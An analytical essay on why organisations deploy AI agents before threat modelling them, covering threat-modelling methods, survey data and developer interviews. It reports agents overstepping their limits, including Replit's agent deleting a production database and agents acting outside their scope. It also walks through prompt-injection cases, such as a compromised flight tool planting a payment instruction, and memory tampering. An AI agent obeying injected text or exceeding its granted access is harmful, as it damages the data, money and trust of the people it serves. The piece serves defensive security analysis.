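# Why organisations deploy AI agents before threat modelling them, and what changes that

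## What threat modelling is and why it comes before deployment

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools, with limited human approval. Threat modelling means working out, from a system's design, what could go wrong, who or what could cause it, and what to do about it. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) tells organisations that they must anticipate what could go wrong with agents and assess how it would affect their operations. This guidance comes from Australia's national cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and five partner agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

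In practice, threat modelling seems to lag behind deployment. Leath and Huang (2026), in *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models*, write that every security team they talk to has developers deploying agents, and that the threat models do not follow. Their account describes the problem clearly, but it is testimony rather than measurement, and they have a scanning tool to promote.

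### The parts of an agent

Leath and Huang ran their tool on an agent they consider typical, and it is a good example of how agents are built. Its central part is the *model*, which takes in text and produces text. The developer's *instructions* tell the model its job and how to behave. The agent has five *tools*, which are programs that carry out actions specified in the model's output. They run commands on the computer, read and write files, browse the web, query a database and send notifications to other systems. *Credentials*, such as keys and passwords, give the agent access to those systems. A *memory* stores past conversations and feeds pieces of them back to the model later. The agent also reads *outside text* as it works, including users' messages, web pages, files and replies from tools.

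Each part can fail in familiar ways. A stolen key, for example, is a threat whether or not a language model was using it. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025), a review of attacks on systems that contain language models, points out that these systems inherit the threats to ordinary software and add new ones specific to the model.

### Four questions

Most threat modelling today follows four questions, which the security engineer Adam Shostack developed and refined over about eight years. Shostack (2024), in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, has a team ask itself:

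1. what it is working on;
2. what can go wrong;
3. what it will do about each problem;
4. whether it did the job well.

For the five-tool agent, a sketch of the parts above, with arrows showing how data moves between them, answers the first question. Following the arrows answers the second. A user's message goes to the model, and the model's output goes straight to the tools. In the agent that Leath and Huang scanned, nothing between the model and the tools checks whether the request is allowed. Anyone who can steer the model can therefore run commands on the host computer, read and change the database, and send the results out through the notification tool.

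The team then has to decide how to respond. Shostack lists four options: reduce the risk, eliminate it, accept it or transfer it to someone else. Here the team might require a person's approval for changes to the database, remove the command tool, tolerate the occasional misdirected notification, and buy insurance against what remains. For the last question, the team checks whether the sketch was accurate and whether anyone made the changes. Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, a statement by fifteen practitioners including Shostack, sets the gentler standard of a "good enough" job.

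Shostack's earlier book, as reproduced in Packt's *How To Use This Book*, opened threat modelling with the question "What are you building?" Shostack later dropped "building" because it pushes teams to re-examine the whole system, including finished parts, every time they change something. The narrower focus is sensible for most software but risky for agents, because tools that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. An agent that reads private files, for example, can leak them once it has an email tool. Shostack acknowledges that some practitioners worry about such combined threats, but replies that ever-wider analysis yields proportionally less that a team can act on. For agents, the wider analysis is probably worth the effort, and a team that adds one tool should re-examine all of them.

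To help answer the second question, many teams use STRIDE, a checklist from Microsoft named after the initials of six kinds of threat.

| Category | What it means | Example with an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Posing as someone or something else | A stranger's program poses as a company's booking agent and collects card numbers |
| Tampering | Changing data or code without permission | Someone plants a false bank account number in the agent's memory, and the agent pays it next month |
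| Repudiation | Denying an action when no record can settle the matter | An employee denies ordering a deletion, and the log shows only the agent's shared account |
| Information disclosure | Letting data reach people who should not have it | The agent copies a customer's file into a message to an outside address |
| Denial of service | Making a system unavailable | A booby-trapped web page traps the agent in a loop that uses up its budget |
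| Elevation of privilege | Gaining rights one was never given | A stranger who can only send email gets the agent to run an administrator's commands |

Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, calls STRIDE a good starting point that needs substantial additions for agents, because it doesn't cover unpredictable decisions or interactions between agents. Most of the examples in the table also involve an attacker, but an agent can wipe a database without one by misreading its task, so "who or what could cause it" has to include the agent itself.

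### How it differs from testing and monitoring

Penetration testers attack a working system and report the vulnerabilities they managed to exploit. Exploiting a vulnerability proves that it exists, but testers need something to attack, and what they find depends partly on chance. *Threat Modeling*, an introductory guide on Shostack's website, contrasts starting from the architecture with responding to "random" issues from such tests. A threat model needs only a design, but it consists of conjectures, some of which will turn out to be wrong or not worth addressing.

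Model evaluation measures how a model behaves on a set of trial tasks, for example how often it obeys hostile instructions hidden in a document. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, cite a finding that even advanced models failed to withstand such attacks about 85% of the time. Newer models may well do better, but the failure rate doesn't show what happens when an attack succeeds. That depends on the tools and credentials the deploying organisation gives the agent, which the model's evaluators have no way of knowing in advance.

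Monitoring after launch catches problems nobody foresaw, which design reviews and tests can't be relied on to do, but it catches them only after they have begun. If an agent has already sent a payment or deleted the only copy of a file, the log can only record the loss. The joint guidance from ASD's ACSC asks for both foresight and ongoing visibility. Foresight supports the later work, since the Threat Modeling Manifesto expects the list of threats to guide testing and post-deployment work, so that testers know what to target and operators know what to record.

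A threat model doesn't oblige anyone to act on it. An organisation also needs a release gate, a check that a system must pass before it goes live, and someone with the power to refuse the release. Leath and Huang describe a similar, automated check. Their tool scans each proposed change to an agent's code and blocks the change if it introduces a critical threat. The scan is quick and runs on every change, but because it reads code, it examines in depth only the parts of an agent that are defined in code. The infrastructure the agent runs on needs other checks.

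### Is an early fix really cheaper?

The usual argument for threat modelling at the design stage is that it saves money. Shostack compares it to the carpenter's rule of measuring twice and cutting once. Changes to finished software also affect the software that depends on it, and a team that discovers a risk late has fewer choices and more arguments about priorities. *Security-First Approach to API Pipeline Development with Zero-Trust Architecture* (2026) repeats a common estimate that a vulnerability can cost 10 to 100 times more to fix after deployment than during coding.

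The figures for how much more a late fix costs are poorly sourced. A popular version, from the textbook author Roger Pressman, puts the cost of a fix at 1 unit during design, 6.5 just before testing, 15 during testing and 60 to 100 after release. *Rubric*, an online note on the history of these ratios, reports that Pressman cites a set of IBM course notes from 1981. *I \*\*\*\*ing hate Science* (2021), from the newsletter Computer Things, adds that the "IBM Systems Sciences Institute", which many articles credit with the research, seems to have been an internal training programme, if it existed at all.

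*Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) traced the citations more systematically and found that nearly all of them led to one book from 1981. A 2004 report on NASA projects had listed nine sources for the effect, but only one had real project data behind it, and four were invented examples. The team then tested the claim on 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014 whose developers had logged their time to the minute. Design mistakes took a median of 11 minutes to fix at design review and 13 minutes at system test. For requirements mistakes, the medians were 13 and 24 minutes, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the one comparison that stood out, mistakes from the planning stage took three times as long to fix in unit testing as in the earliest review. The older literature had reported increases of 37 to 250 times.

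That finding undermines the folklore, but it does not settle the matter for security. The data stop before release, which is when the large ratios are supposed to appear. All the projects used one disciplined development method, most were small, and the defects were of every kind, including typing errors in documentation. Engineers at Toshiba and IBM reported post-release ratios of 137 and 117 to 1 for large projects, but nobody outside the companies has seen the underlying numbers.

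The best security-specific evidence is about process. *Time for Addressing Software Security Issues* (ben Othmane, Chehrazi and colleagues, 2015) examines how the software company SAP fixes vulnerabilities. Before release, the development team handles a flaw itself, fairly informally. After release, a case manager has to confirm the report, bring in the developers and often a separate maintenance team, have the fix adapted to older versions still in use, put it through a special security test and publish a patch. This very likely costs more, but the study gives no single multiplier, and in its models the time to fix a flaw is linked mostly to the component, the project, the team and how close the release date is.

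Design flaws may also be the most expensive to fix. Computer Things, after reviewing the research, tentatively concludes that the bugs that take longest to fix tend to be design problems, such as features that interact badly, which are the kind threat modelling is meant to find. However, ACCU's *Increase in defect fixing costs with distance from original mistake*, a blog post, dismisses claims of order-of-magnitude cost increases as folklore. It makes the fair point that looking for flaws early also costs money, and that people who will not read a requirements document may be willing to try out running software.

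Fixing a flaw at the design stage is probably cheaper than fixing it after launch, but nobody knows by how much. The case for threat modelling agents before launch does not depend on the size of the saving. Removing a permission from an agent may take a minute whether it is done before or after launch. But if the agent goes live first, it has that permission, along with real credentials to real systems, until someone removes it, and the harm it does in that time can far exceed the cost of the fix.

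### What agents add to the problem

Ordinary programs try to keep commands apart from data, but a language model receives both as text in a single stream. This makes it vulnerable to prompt injection, in which text placed in material an agent reads makes it follow an outsider's instructions. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C blames developers who combine their own instructions with untrusted content and then act as if there were a firm boundary between them. Current models do not enforce one. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to arrange a five-day trip to Paris. The agent queries a flight-search tool that an attacker has compromised, and the reply includes an instruction to authorise a $500 payment to the attacker's account. An agent with loose enough permissions may make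 the payment.

Better filters will help but may never be enough. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* reports the centre's warning that the weakness may never go away entirely, and its advice to concentrate on limiting the damage. The main way to do so is least privilege, an old principle of giving a person or program only the access its task needs. Zhang and colleagues add that any extra access should end as soon as the action that required it is over. The Paris agent doesn't need to be able to pay while it is still comparing flights, and if it can't pay, the planted note has no effect. According to TechInformed, the agencies behind the 2026 guidance also warn against giving agents broad or unrestricted access and advise starting with low-risk tasks.

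Agents also behave differently from one run to the next. A conventional program follows paths that its developers wrote, so an analyst can list the points where data passes from a less trusted part to a more trusted one. Leath and Huang observe that in an agent, the model's output determines at runtime which of those points a request will cross. A team that models only the behaviour it expects or saw in a demonstration will miss most of the important risks. A safer approach is to ask what the agent's tools and credentials would allow in the worst case.

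An agent can also change after it has been approved. If a developer adds a tool, a colleague rewrites the instructions to improve performance, or someone connects a new memory store or swaps in a newer model, the threat model no longer matches the system. Users can change the system too, without touching any code. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 agent products and found that all of them rely on people to keep the agent within limits, through approval prompts, access restrictions or written policies. But people tire of approval prompts and click "always allow", and each click widens the agent's access, with no orderly way to narrow it again. Wang and colleagues blame over-broad access for the best-known accident of this kind, in which Replit's coding agent deleted a production database in July 2025. Approval at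 launch therefore needs to come with a rule about which later changes require a new review.

Security specialists have developed methods for these problems. The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026* (2025), which more than 100 contributors helped write, gives teams a starting list of threats, including hijacked behaviour, misused tools and abused identities. MAESTRO, which Huang published in February 2025, divides an agent system into seven layers, from the underlying model up to the marketplace of agents around it. Teams then look for what could go wrong within each layer and between layers.

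Lack of a method is not what stops organisations from threat modelling their agents, so anyone who wants the work done earlier has to find another way to bring that about, such as development rules, purchasing conditions or underwriting. Development rules are an organisation's own requirements for how its staff build software. They often take the form of a secure development lifecycle, a set of security tasks required at fixed stages, including threat modelling. Purchasing conditions are security demands that a supplier must meet before a customer will buy. Underwriting is an insurer's decision whether to cover a risk, at what price and on what conditions.

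## What surveys say about deploying first and reviewing later

More organisations now check the security of AI tools before using them. In the survey behind the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), 64% had a process for doing so, up from 37% in 2025. That 64% consists of 40% that reviewed their tools periodically and 24% that assessed them only once. Roughly a third had no process for checking security before deployment.

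That third is probably the firmest evidence that organisations deploy without review. The World Economic Forum does not sell security software, unlike most of the companies that have paid for surveys about agents, and respondents have little reason to report a gap that doesn't exist. The 64% is harder to interpret, because an organisation can have a process that half its departments ignore. Respondents answered for the whole organisation, so the result can't show whether any particular agent went through the process. They also answered about AI tools in general. A check designed for chatbots might cover where the supplier stores data but not what a tool could do with a database password, which matters far more for an agent.

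Agents keep changing after approval, so a single assessment is less useful for them than for most software. The 40% with periodic reviews are better placed, but how much they catch depends on how often they review and whether adding a tool triggers a review.

Some organisations have written policies on agents but haven't formally adopted them. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), a survey of 445 IT and security professionals, reports that half had at least partly documented their policies on agents, but only 31% had formally adopted one. Responsibility is often unclear too. Palmer's *AI Agent Adoption Creates Risk as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* (2026) reports on a survey of 2,050 IT operations and engineering staff by Splunk, a Cisco company, in which 38% said their organisation had no clearly defined owner for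 monitoring AI. The question was about monitoring rather than approval, but organisations that haven't assigned monitoring may well not have decided who can refuse to approve an agent either.

### Four surveys about agents

Agents are already common in large companies. According to Microsoft's *80% of Fortune 500 use active AI Agents* (2026), four in five of the largest American companies use them. In Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026*, a March 2026 survey by a company that sells login and access software, 92% of 292 executives reported moderate or widespread use. However, Okta's question gave Microsoft Copilot and GitHub Copilot as examples of autonomous agents, and many people use those products as chatbots or to complete lines of code. Some of the "agents" in these figures can therefore do very little without a person.

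Four other surveys come closer to measuring whether organisations deploy agents before reviewing them. The most quoted figure, that only 14.4% of agents went live with full security and IT approval, comes from Gravitee, which sells software for managing agents and the interfaces they use. Opinion Matters, a research firm, polled 750 senior technology leaders for Gravitee, 500 in the United States and 250 in the United Kingdom, according to IT Brief's *Half of corporate AI agents running without oversight* (2026). Shadow AI Watch, an incident-tracking website, reports the 14.4% figure and dates the poll to December 2025.

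It is unclear whether Gravitee's 14.4% is a share of agents or of organisations. *85.6% of Your Deployed Agents Don't Have Full IT Approval* (Dumbris, 2026) first treats it as a share of agents, but a few paragraphs later describes it as the share of organisations that have approved every agent they run. A company that has approved 99 of its 100 agents would have an almost perfect record on the first reading but would be among the 85.6% that fell short on the second. Unreviewed agents could therefore be the norm, or most companies could have only a few. On either reading, agents with partial approval count as failures. Shadow AI Watch also calls the poll of 750 leaders "separate", so the 14.4% may come from a different group of respondents.

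Reports of another Gravitee figure conflict. IT Brief reports that 47% of agents run without oversight, whereas Quinn, in *1.5 Million Enterprise AI Agents At Risk of ‘Going Rogue’*, reports that companies monitor or secure only 47% of them, which leaves 53% ungoverned. The estimate of 1.5 million ungoverned agents out of 3 million fits both versions only because 47% and 53% are both close to half.

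The second survey is about agents that security teams did not know they had. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a not-for-profit body, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals online in January 2026. Token Security, which sells tools for discovering agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire. Of the respondents, 82% reported discovering at least one previously unknown agent in the past year, and 41% said that it had happened several times. The press release headline states that 82% of enterprises "have" unknown agents, but the figure includes any company that found one agent and shut it down the same day.

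Even so, the finding that 82% of respondents had discovered unknown agents is good evidence that organisations deploy first. If security staff discovered an agent when it was already running, they can't have reviewed it before launch, although another department might have. The Cloud Security Alliance sees a contradiction between this finding and the 68% of respondents who were highly confident that they could see their agents. At least half the respondents must be in both groups, but their confidence may be justified. A team that has just installed a good discovery tool will find agents it didn't know about and feel more confident as a result.

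*TrendAI flags agentic AI risks in enterprise deployment* (Knowles, 2026) reports a survey by TrendAI, a security company, of 3,700 business and IT decision-makers in 23 countries. Of these, 67% had felt pressure to approve AI despite security concerns. The question was about AI in general, and people can feel pressure without giving in to it. More tellingly, about one in seven said their concerns were "extreme" and that the organisation overrode them to keep up with competitors and internal demand. These people had already thought, at least informally, about what could go wrong. More threat modelling would not have helped them much without a release gate and someone with the authority to refuse.

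The boldest finding is that 90% of respondents were deploying agents faster than their security teams could "evaluate or govern them", according to *AI agents are breaking things and organisations know it* (Economist Enterprise, 2026). Economist Enterprise, the business-services arm of The Economist Group, ran the survey with Rubrik, which sells tools for recovering data and undoing agents' mistakes. Between December 2025 and January 2026, they surveyed 804 executives at vice-president level or above in nine countries, all at companies that had at least $500 million in annual revenue and were already running agents.

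That wording joins two complaints. An executive whose security team reviews every agent before launch but struggles to monitor them afterwards could agree with it. Many of the respondents were business leaders, who may know little about what their security teams can handle. Agreement with a similar statement was much lower in TrendAI's survey, where 57% said that AI was advancing faster than they could secure it. IT Brief reports that in another Rubrik survey, of more than 1,600 IT and security leaders, 86% expected agents to outpace their security guardrails within the next year. If 90% of large companies had already fallen behind, most security leaders would not describe that as still to come.

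Most large organisations probably have, or recently had, at least one agent that no security team reviewed before launch. It is unclear how many of their agents launched this way, because only Gravitee has offered a number and its meaning is disputed.

### Why incident rates run from 47% to 98%

Most of these sponsors also asked whether agents had caused trouble, and the answers vary enormously. Four more surveys fill in the range:

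- The survey of 445 professionals described above, which the security company Zenity paid for, gives the lowest rate.
- VentureBeat, a technology publisher, surveyed 107 enterprises, as AInauten's *The agent security gap* reports.
- Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), a research firm, surveyed 202 technology and security leaders for Cequence Security, as Mascellino reports in *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (2026).
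- AvePoint, which sells data governance software, surveyed 750 leaders with Osterman Research, as IDM's *One in Five Firms Blind to Unsanctioned AI Agents* reports.

| Paid for by | Reported by | Respondents | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zenity | Cloud Security Alliance | 445 | A security incident involving an agent | 47% |
| VentureBeat | AInauten | 107 | A confirmed agent security incident or a near-miss | 54% |
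| Okta | Okta | 292 | An AI-related security issue or close call | 58% |
| Token Security | Cloud Security Alliance | 418 | An incident related to an agent | 65% |
| Cequence | Mascellino | 202 | An agent acting outside its intended scope | 65% |
| Gravitee | IT Brief | 750 | A security or privacy incident, experienced or suspected | 88% |
| AvePoint | IDM | 750 | At least one agent-related breach | 88% |
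| Rubrik | Economist Enterprise | 804 | A "disruptive" incident related to an agent | 98% |

Much of the spread in reported incident rates comes from how the surveys define an incident. EMA's 65% combines the 29% whose agents did measurable harm, such as exposing data or losing money, with about 36% who caught the problem in time. Excluding these near-misses would lower the rate to 29%. Gravitee's 88% includes organisations that only suspected an incident, and the summary does not separate them from those that confirmed one.

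Zenity's survey produces different headline figures depending on which answers are counted. Of its respondents, 47% reported a security incident, 53% had seen agents exceed their permissions, and only 8% said that agents never did. Zenity's chief executive described violations as "routine for 9 in 10 organizations", a figure that seems to count everyone who did not answer "never".

The Cloud Security Alliance ran both the Zenity and Token Security surveys, a couple of months apart, using online questionnaires for IT and security professionals and samples of similar size. In the Zenity survey, 47% of respondents reported *security* incidents. In the Token Security survey, 65% reported incidents of any kind, which could include non-security failures such as an agent breaking something. The gap is too wide for chance alone if the samples were random. Agents may have spread between the two surveys,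 but the difference in wording probably explains more of the gap.

Every figure in the table is also the share of organisations with *at least one* incident, and this share grows with the number of agents. Suppose each agent has a 1% chance of a disruptive incident in a year, independently of the others. A company with *n* agents then has a 1 − 0.99ⁿ chance of at least one incident, which is about 10% for ten agents and 98% for 400. Economist Enterprise surveyed only large companies that already ran agents, so a very high rate could occur whether individual agents go wrong often or hardly ever.

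Careful organisations may report more incidents because they notice more. Sinch, a communications company, surveyed 2,527 senior decision-makers and found that 74% of enterprises had rolled back or shut down a customer-facing agent after deployment. According to the University of Georgia's *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents*, the share rose to 81% among those with the most mature governance. These companies probably detect problems sooner, are readier to withdraw an agent, or run more of them, since better governance is unlikely to make agents worse.

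Some of the surveys' sponsors also have a commercial interest in the results. Token Security sells agent discovery, and it reported that companies had agents they didn't know about. Rubrik sells recovery, and it complained in the accompanying press release that companies spend too much on prevention and not enough on recovery. Sponsors can get such results without falsifying anything, by defining incidents broadly and surveying people who deal with agents all day. VentureBeat does not sell security products, and its 54% is near the bottom of the table even though it includes near-misses. This is weak evidence that vendors inflate the rates, since VentureBeat surveyed only 107 enterprises.

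None of these rates measures deployment without review, because the respondents did not say whether the agents that failed had been reviewed, and some certainly had. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) describes VentureBeat's August 2026 survey. Among the surveyed companies, which test agents before deployment, 61% had released an agent or another language-model feature within the past year that passed the tests and then failed in front of customers.

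### Nobody seems to ask about threat modelling

The published summaries of these surveys mention no questions about threat modelling. The closest measures are in the Token Security survey. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026) reports that 59% of organisations clearly document what each agent is for, 68% review agents' permissions and 66% have clear guardrails on what agents may do.

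Those fairly high figures are the best evidence that organisations do some design work early. But documenting an agent's purpose helps answer the first of Shostack's four questions, "What are we working on?", and setting permissions and guardrails belongs to the third, "What are we going to do about it?" Neither addresses the second, "What can go wrong?" An organisation can set guardrails by copying a supplier's defaults, without considering how an attacker might use an agent's email tool together with its file reader.

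EMA's results suggest that many have not considered it. In its survey, 94% of respondents were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 32.7% based that access on least privilege. So at least 61% were confident that access was limited without using the usual method to limit it. Christopher Steffen, who wrote EMA's report, says the gap is "between what's written down and what's enforced".

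Researchers would get better evidence by asking about the last agent an organisation deployed instead of the organisation as a whole. They could ask whether anyone wrote down what could go wrong before the agent received its credentials, and whether the design changed as a result. Until someone asks this of a decent sample, the claim that organisations deploy agents before threat modelling them rests on practitioners' testimony, such as Leath and Huang's, and on indirect figures like these.

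### Companies that held agents back

Many companies have also delayed agents over security. In AvePoint's survey, 86% had postponed agent deployments because of data security and governance concerns. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* reports that 67.8% of respondents to EMA's survey had seen a security or governance review delay or stop a deployment. Okta's *Survey*, a January 2026 poll of 150 IT and security decision-makers, found that security concerns were slowing agent adoption at 69% of organisations.

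These results are compatible with nearly everyone deploying too fast, because a single delayed project is enough for a company to be counted as delaying agents. The incident rates have the same weakness. A company can delay its customer-service agent for six months and approve forty others with little scrutiny. Among AvePoint's respondents, 86% had delayed agents and 88% had suffered agent breaches, so most must have done both. Vendors of governance software also benefit from reporting delays as much as breaches, since both are reasons to buy it.

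EMA's 67.8% still matters because it means many companies have reviews with real power to stop an agent. But those reviews may come after the pilot has already exposed the company. EMA found that companies had ended or indefinitely paused 30% of their agent pilots, and that security was a major factor in 48.5% of those cases, or roughly one in seven of all pilots. Many of the abandoned pilots already had credentials and access to production systems, and nobody had cleaned them up.

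Other companies limit what agents do rather than delay deploying them. *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key* (Salivio, 2026) reports on a Stack Overflow survey of 1,100 developers and technology professionals, in which use had risen sharply but most organisations still restricted agents' autonomy. In a July 2025 survey of 603 leaders, only 6% fully trusted agents with core business processes (Fortune, 2025). Only 13% of the organisations in the Token Security survey ran agents with full autonomy. Keeping an agent on minor tasks is a sensible security control even without a threat model, provided that its credentials are as limited as its tasks.

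Figures from VentureBeat, reported by Plumb, suggest growing caution. In July 2026, 75% of respondents at companies with autonomous agents either allowed some production changes with automated tests but no human review, or were building systems to allow them within a year. In August, the figure fell to 56%, while the share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

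The samples are small. Renascence puts the July sample at 108 enterprises. The August figure of 56% is based on about 118 of 140 respondents, because the other 16% did not deploy autonomous agents. If these were random samples, a fall of 19 points would be too large to attribute to chance. But they were separate groups of volunteers from VentureBeat's readers and panel members. More of the August group had the final say over AI purchases, but that doesn't explain the fall, because the figure also fell among such people, from 88% to 61%.

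A third survey makes the trend look less certain. VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026) reports that in June, two-thirds of 157 enterprises allowed or were building towards such changes. In chronological order, the three figures are about 67%, 75% and 56%. Companies rarely loosen their release policies one month and tighten them the next, so differences in who answered probably account for part of the movement. The June figure may also cover all respondents, including those without autonomous agents. The comparable August figure would then be 47%, which would make the decline since June steeper.

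It is also unclear what respondents were agreeing to. Plumb writes about agents that deploy code or system changes on their own, while VentureBeat's July article on the June survey is about deploying changes to the agents themselves. A company might accept automated tests for a small update to an agent's instructions and still require a person to approve anything the agent does to a live database. The 56% also includes companies that only planned to allow unreviewed changes. In August, only 32% of companies with autonomous agents already allowed them, and only for specific low-risk agents or changes. The August result is a reasonable sign that human approval is not disappearing, but it is weak evidence that companies changed course that summer.

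### Unsanctioned agents

All these reviews depend on someone asking for approval. An unsanctioned agent, which an employee uses at work without the security team's approval or knowledge, does not go through them. In Zenity's survey, 54% of organisations reported having between one and 100 unsanctioned agents.

OpenClaw became the best-known example in early 2026, and syzygysys' *The Governance Gap* lists an "OpenClaw Crisis" that January and February among its real-world incidents. Okta describes OpenClaw as an agent that can run on an employee's computer, execute commands, open files, move data between applications and keep a long-term memory. An employee who installs it on a work laptop chooses the tools, supplies the credentials and decides when to start using it, quite possibly the same afternoon. Security reviews usually take place when a developer submits code for a scan or a buyer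 signs a contract, and neither happens in this case.

Employees who use AI tools without approval rarely do so because they don't know the rules. Okta also surveyed 492 office workers, and 52% had used AI tools, including ordinary chatbots, without approval. Their most common reasons were that their own accounts were easier to use (80%) and that their team considered it normal (78%). Another reason, given by 57%, was that the approval process was too slow or difficult, and only 6% did not know they needed approval. A stricter process would probably lead more people to bypass it. Okta recommends making the approved tools the easiest to use, though it sells access software and so has a commercial interest in that advice. Limiting employees' own accounts helps whatever they install, because an agent that uses an employee's login can reach only what that employee can.

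## Why agent developers at IBM put risk work second

Surveys show that many agents go live before anyone reviews them, but interviews are better for finding out why. For *The Perils of Agency* (2026), Lee, He and colleagues interviewed 35 IBM developers from different product teams. All of them built agents that people use directly, most often for customer support, IT or internal company services.

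Agent developers at IBM had to balance risk work against everything else their products needed. They attended to risks that could make an agent fail at its task or put users off, but often postponed those that would take a lot of resources to reduce or that seemed to be someone else's responsibility.

### How the study worked

Before the interview, each developer went through a list of known agent risks and rated how relevant each was to their product. The researchers picked five of the relevant risks at random. In the roughly hour-long interview, the developer ranked the five by how important they were to address and explained the order. The developer of a sales and marketing agent, for example, ranked redundant actions, which frustrate users, above attacks on the systems the agent relies on.

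Each developer then did a bow-tie analysis of one risk their team had already tried to reduce. A bow-tie diagram puts the risk in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. Preventive controls go between the causes and the risk, and protective controls, which limit the damage, go between the risk and its consequences. For example, one risk is that an agent leaks confidential sales data. One cause is that the agent can both read the sales database and search Google, so it could include the data in a search. The preventive control one developer described was never to let the agent use those two tools together. A protective control might be to replace customers' names with dummy data, so that a leak reveals less.

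The exercise largely overlaps with Shostack's questions about what can go wrong and what to do about it. But the developers did it at the researchers' request, after their teams had chosen controls. The study doesn't show how many teams had done anything similar before launch.

### What got in the way

Lee and colleagues counted how many developers raised each obstacle to risk work.

| Obstacle | Developers (of 35) | What they described |
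|---|---|---|
| Engineering cost | 22 | Controls complicate a complex system and need upkeep after launch |
| Another team's risk | 15 | The problem lies in a part that someone else built, or outside the developer's role |
| Lost agent performance | 12 | Limits on tools or data make the agent less capable |
| Business priorities | 10 | New features come first |
| Time pressure | 9 | Products and models change faster than teams can add safeguards |
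| No established guidance | 9 | Agents are too new for settled practices or experienced colleagues |

The counts cover only the obstacles developers mentioned in conversation, so some who never mentioned deadlines may still have had them. The categories also overlap, since an engineer's time is both a cost and a reason for missing a deadline. Even so, more than twice as many developers mentioned engineering cost as mentioned time pressure, which suggests that longer deadlines alone would not solve the problem. A control costs money for as long as the agent runs, because attackers keep finding new prompt injections.

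The 15 developers who saw risks as someone else's responsibility are more worrying for threat modelling, because it has to cover the whole system. Agents often combine models, tools and smaller agents from several teams. One developer's agent depended on a tool with a vulnerability that was "not a priority" for the team that owned the tool, so the developer's team had to find a workaround. Another developer promised to make the agent's behaviour as reproducible as possible, but considered anything beyond that "the organization's responsibility". If every team takes that view, nobody examines what the parts can do together. A release gate could help, but only if whoever runs it is responsible for the finished agent.

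In the ranking exercise, developers ranked a risk higher if it threatened the quality of the agent's work (14 of 35), users' willingness to adopt it (13) or its safe running in production (12). Eleven also considered the legal and financial penalties for breaking regulations. One developer prioritised leaks of personal data to outside tools because clients were always worried about such leaks. Outside pressure evidently reaches developers when a client or regulator cares about a specific risk.

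### Controls that make an agent less useful

The study's central finding is that many controls work by taking away what makes an agent valuable. Developers reduced autonomy by requiring a person to approve actions (7 of 35), restricted which tools the agent could use and how (8), or gave it easier tasks (5). The most common restriction was to set some of the agent's steps or responses in advance (15).

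One IT team replaced a keyword search with an agent that wrote its own database queries. The agent was more adaptable, but its results were harder to repeat, and it now runs as a "predefined workflow". That is probably safer, but it is also closer to the ordinary software the agent was supposed to improve on. Another developer said that "the more you limit these tools, the less valued [it] is".

The benefit of a control is also uncertain. Seventeen developers worried that their controls were inconsistent, often because the controls themselves used language models, which can also make mistakes. Thirteen said that mature controls for agents did not exist yet. A team considering a control may therefore face a definite loss of usefulness for an unknown gain in safety, so it is not surprising that teams often decide against it.

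Some controls reduce an agent's usefulness much less. Nine developers controlled which data and tools their agents could use, in some cases by giving an agent the same data permissions as the person using it. Users can then still see everything they are entitled to see. Least privilege also has little effect on usefulness when a task's needs are clear, because it removes only access the agent would never have used. Security and usefulness conflict more in open-ended agents, since nobody can list in advance everything they will need.

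Restrictions can even improve a product. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 306 practitioners and conducted 20 interview-based case studies. Its main survey results cover the 86 systems that were in production or pilot use, 68% of which took at most ten steps before a person stepped in. Reliability was the teams' biggest development challenge, and they deliberately gave up some capability to achieve it. A less capable but more consistent agent may be worth more to a customer, so the conflict between safety and usefulness is probably weaker than the IBM interviews alone suggest. The data are from April to November 2025, and teams may have allowed longer runs since then.

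### How far the IBM findings reach

IBM is a large company with an internal AI ethics board and AI governance software, yet nine developers there said that agents were too new for established practices. Companies with less support may well have a bigger problem. But IBM's clients include banks and other regulated businesses, which may make its developers more alert to compliance than most.

Every participant had already done some risk work on an agent, so the study leaves out teams that never thought about risk and very likely understates how much of an obstacle ignorance is. The interviewer also worked at IBM at the time, and some developers may have been reluctant to admit careless practices to a colleague.

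"Risk" in the study also covers more than security. Inaccuracy was the most common concern, raised by 19 developers, while 14 raised leaks of confidential information and 10 raised attacks on the systems an agent uses. The obstacles to securing an agent may differ from the obstacles to making it accurate, because customers notice wrong answers long before they notice excessive permissions.

### Developers who know the danger

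In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) studied 203 developers who use coding agents and found no sign that those who knew more about the dangers were more careful. This suggests that lack of awareness isn't the main reason developers skip risk work. Of the 201 who answered the question, 147 (73%) knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents. Of those 147, 70% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review, compared with 43% of the 46 who reported knowing of none.

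Knowing about incidents probably doesn't make people careless. Heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more actions. When Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long respondents had used agents, those who knew of an incident still had 2.8 times the odds of approving without close review. But the adjustment can't rule out other explanations, such as some respondents knowing about an incident because they caused it by approving something carelessly.

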